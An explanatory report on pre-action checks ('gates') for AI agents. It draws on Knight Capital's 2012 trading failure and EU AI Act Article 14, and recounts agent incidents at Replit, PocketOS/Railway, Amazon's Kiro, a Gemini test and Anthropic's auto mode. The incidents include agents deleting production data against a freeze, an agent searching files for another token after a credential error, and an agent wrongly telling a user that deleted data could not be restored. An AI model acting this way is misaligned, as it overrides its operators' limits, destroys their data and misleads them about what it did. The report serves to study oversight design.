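The draft has a reference implementation called onedoor, and Saha reports its faults. When the September version appeared, onedoor rejected the draft's example of a payment because the amount was written as text. One of the five acting components built for onedoor reported the outcome when it received the permit, before the action had run. On one computer, a full cycle of decision and report took about 0.49 milliseconds. Saha gives no error rates, which would depend mainly on the rules each company wrote.

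The protocol's guarantees assume complete mediation and an acting component that performs the action it submitted.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Some laws do require a check before each action, such as the US market-access rule for brokers' orders. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is broader and less specific. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

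- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button

None of this requires approval of every action, but the article makes one exception for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

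High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. A shop's refund agent wouldn't normally count, nor would the agent handling the $8.2 million commercial property.

The duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for most of these uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

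Article 14 may still lead some providers to build a gate, because oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Being able to reverse an output helps little once an agent has sent confidential data or an irrecoverable payment. Holding such actions for a person to review may be the only effective oversight. A judge model alone would not meet the requirement, because the article requires oversight by people.

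## Incident reports: checks that were missing, failed or worked

A good incident report can describe a failure step by step, including which checks ran and what they missed, but it can't show how common such failures are. Failures that did a lot of damage are also more likely to become public. The best-documented case of an automated system acting without an adequate check happened at a stockbroker, years before AI agents existed.

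### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its software made millions of trades that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated and settled the case with an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

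The failure began in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders ("parent orders") into smaller "child orders" and sent those to the exchanges.

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was full. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the SMARS servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.
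4. From 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
5. Seven servers then handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full.
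6. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

In 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy those shares.

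#### The missing check at the exit

Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but the extra orders originated inside SMARS. The SEC found no adequate control on what came out, such as a comparison between the orders leaving SMARS and those that had entered it. For a new child order of x shares, a minimal rule would be

filled + pending + x ≤ ordered

If a customer had ordered 1,000 shares and Knight had already bought 1,000, this rule would block any further child orders. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were filled, but SMARS never received that information.

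A limit on the firm's total exposure could also have stopped the orders. Many of the unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million per second, so if they had all gone into that account, an automatic stop would have triggered within about a second.

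Knight instead relied on people watching a screen that showed positions after the trades had happened. The screen gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened but couldn't quickly find their source.

#### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

An SEC rule in force since 2011 already required brokers to check orders before they reached the market. The rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), combines permission checks, admissibility checks and after-the-fact review:

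| Control | What the broker must do |
|---|---|
| Permission check | Limit access to people and accounts it has approved |
| Admissibility check | Reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates |
| After-the-fact review | Send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately |

The credit and capital limits apply to each customer and to the firm as a whole, so checking an order requires data on other orders. The price and size limits can also cover several orders over a short period. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves. It must review the checks every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

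Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering how SMARS itself might fail. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally kept using test data after an exercise. It fixed the system involved but didn't examine whether other systems could send wrong orders.

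Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

#### How far the comparison with agents goes

A parent order resembles a user's request to an agent, and the child orders resemble the agent's tool calls. Checking the request doesn't show what the program will do in response, so the check has to come after the program has produced the action. Most of Knight's child orders would have looked normal on their own, just as the twentieth $100 refund in an hour would. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, which is another reason not to rely on people watching a screen.

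The comparison is weaker when a gate has to judge whether an action fits the user's request. A program can check a stock order by subtracting the shares already bought from the quantity ordered, but no similar calculation shows whether deleting a database is a reasonable way to fix a login problem. Power Peg also repeated one mistake and had no way to get around a refusal, whereas an agent may try another tool or password.

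### Deletions with valid credentials

In the following agent incidents, the receiving system accepted the credentials presented to it. The accounts come mainly from the companies and customers involved, who had reasons to blame one another. No regulator has published a comparable investigation.

#### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to his company, SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

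At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and live data, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr accepts some of the blame because it had never considered that all three might share a database.

A gate on database commands could have stopped the deletion if it had checked whether live users depended on the database and whether a freeze was in force. The freeze seems to have existed only as text in the conversation, which the agent could ignore. For the gate to check it, the freeze would have had to be part of the recorded state, like the release freeze in Gu and Zhu's Petri net.

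Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that such a deletion "should never be possible". Replit then separated the development and live databases. According to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and only the published app uses the live one. This changes the agent's access rather than adding an admissibility check, and it is simpler because a deletion command in an ordinary session no longer reaches live data, even if the agent has misunderstood something.

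According to Fortune (2025), the agent also told Lemkin after the deletion that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually. People who review an incident therefore need to check the database themselves instead of relying on the agent's description.

#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies and kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion of its production database to April 24. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

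1. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials.
2. It searched for another credential and found a Railway token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
3. It used the token to tell Railway to delete a storage volume.
4. Railway deleted the volume immediately. It contained the production database.

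Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the missing data.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the same command and token. It adds that Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so customers could undo them. The agent instead used an older programming interface (API), where deletions took effect at once.

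Crane writes that every Railway token had full power over an account, but Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, though he concedes that the token creation process didn't make this choice clear. Either way, this token could delete the volume, so a permission check would have allowed the command.

To stop the deletion, a gate at Railway would have needed evidence that a live service was using the volume and that nobody at PocketOS had asked to delete it. The command contained only the volume's ID. Railway could presumably look up whether the volume was in use, but not whether anyone had asked for the deletion. A gate inside Cursor would have had access to the user's request and the token's source, but the ID wouldn't have shown that the volume was in production. That gate might still have blocked the command because of the token. Anthropic's examples of what Claude Code's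 auto mode should block include a very similar case, in which an agent meets a login error and starts searching files for other tokens.

Crane wants cloud providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, but an agent with the right tools could do that. His other suggestion, approval by text message or email, would be safer if the agent couldn't read the messages.

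Railway chose to extend the 48-hour delay to its API. The delay needs no information about what the customer intended, and it leaves time to review a deletion afterward, before the data is permanently lost. The same approach wouldn't work for an email or a leaked password.

Crane also quotes the agent's "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as an admission, but the model wrote it when asked afterwards, and it may not describe what led to the command. The command and the token's permissions are better evidence. Crane also lists earlier Cursor failures, but the list doesn't show how common such failures are.

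#### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage at AWS, the company's cloud division. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent had an operator's permissions and nobody had to review its changes.

Amazon disputes this version and attributes the disruption to "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions. It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It also denies the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

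Both explanations can be true, because the role made the deletion possible and the agent proposed it. A gate could have held the deletion for a second engineer to review if its inputs had shown that customers were using the system and how long rebuilding it would take.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. The wording is also unclear about whether someone reviews each change. If a colleague approves only the access, the review is a permission check, and an agent with that access could still delete the system.

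### A test that reached real systems

In 2026, a configuration error gave a Gemini model internet access during a cybersecurity test, and the model entered three real systems before it recognized the mistake and stopped. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, whose company Coralogix builds controls for agents, argues that the test lacked network isolation, a list of permitted targets, limited credentials and an independent check before each action. A list of the systems in the test would have been enough for that check to refuse all three. Assaraf is commenting as an outside expert, and his diagnosis is not based on an investigation.

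### Actions blocked inside Anthropic

Anthropic describes three occasions when auto mode stopped Claude from taking a harmful action at the company. The table's last column is inferred from these descriptions.

| Situation | Proposed action | What the gate needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| An upload to an internal drive failed | Publish the same report on a public code-sharing site | The site was public, and the user had chosen an internal drive |
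| A long session on a computing cluster | Kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and delete resources | The commands went far beyond the task and would have destroyed training jobs in progress |
| The user asked for read-only access to billing data | Assign a role with full control of the cloud account | How much power the role gave, compared with the request |

In the first case, the gate blocked the publication and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Anthropic says that in all three cases Claude either found a safer method or checked with the user.

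The cloud role case resembles the permissions problems at PocketOS and Amazon, but here the gate intervened before the excessive access was granted. An engineer who manages cloud accounts may well be allowed to assign both roles, so a permission check might not have caught the difference.

Anthropic selected these examples for an article promoting auto mode, and no outsider has verified them. The article includes no logs and no count of the harmful actions that got past the gate in the same period. A prevented action also leaves no damage to inspect, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's prediction of what would have happened.

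The company has disclosed some failures elsewhere. Its internal incident log records agents deleting code branches from a server after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and trying to change the structure of a production database. At launch, auto mode missed 17% of real overreaching actions.

### Comparing the cases

| Gate | Cases | What had to change |
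|---|---|---|
| None | Replit's agent could delete live data, and the Gemini model could reach systems outside its test | Put a check or a barrier in front of the action |
| Not on the route | Railway's delay covered the dashboard but not the API, and Knight's main checks came before SMARS | Cover every route to the effect |
| Knew too little | Railway's API knew that the token was valid but not what it was for, and Knight's price limit didn't count the shares already bought | Give the check the missing facts |
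| Worked, according to Anthropic | The public report, the mass kill and the cloud role | Nothing in these cases |

The Kiro case is hard to classify because the accounts conflict. If the Financial Times is right that nobody had to review the agent's changes, the case belongs in the first row.

Knight and Railway appear in two rows each, and fixing only one of the two problems might not have been enough. Knight's price limit, for example, didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Applying the limit to those orders would have achieved complete mediation for that rule, but it would still have allowed the extra orders as long as their prices stayed within 9.5% of the market price.

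Replit and Railway responded mainly by restricting access or making deletions reversible. These measures are often better than an admissibility check because they don't depend on judging each action correctly. But they can't replace one when the agent's job requires it to make irreversible changes to live systems. For example, a refund agent must be able to send money, so someone or something still has to decide whether each refund is due.

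Requiring human approval for everything that touches production also works badly. Assaraf says this kind of control became too strict fastest, because it stopped agents from doing even basic investigation during an outage. He recommends letting approved read-only queries run automatically, checking reversible changes more closely and sending irreversible ones to a person. A gate that sorts actions this way must also account for the route an action will take, because the same deletion at Railway was reversible from the dashboard but not through the API.
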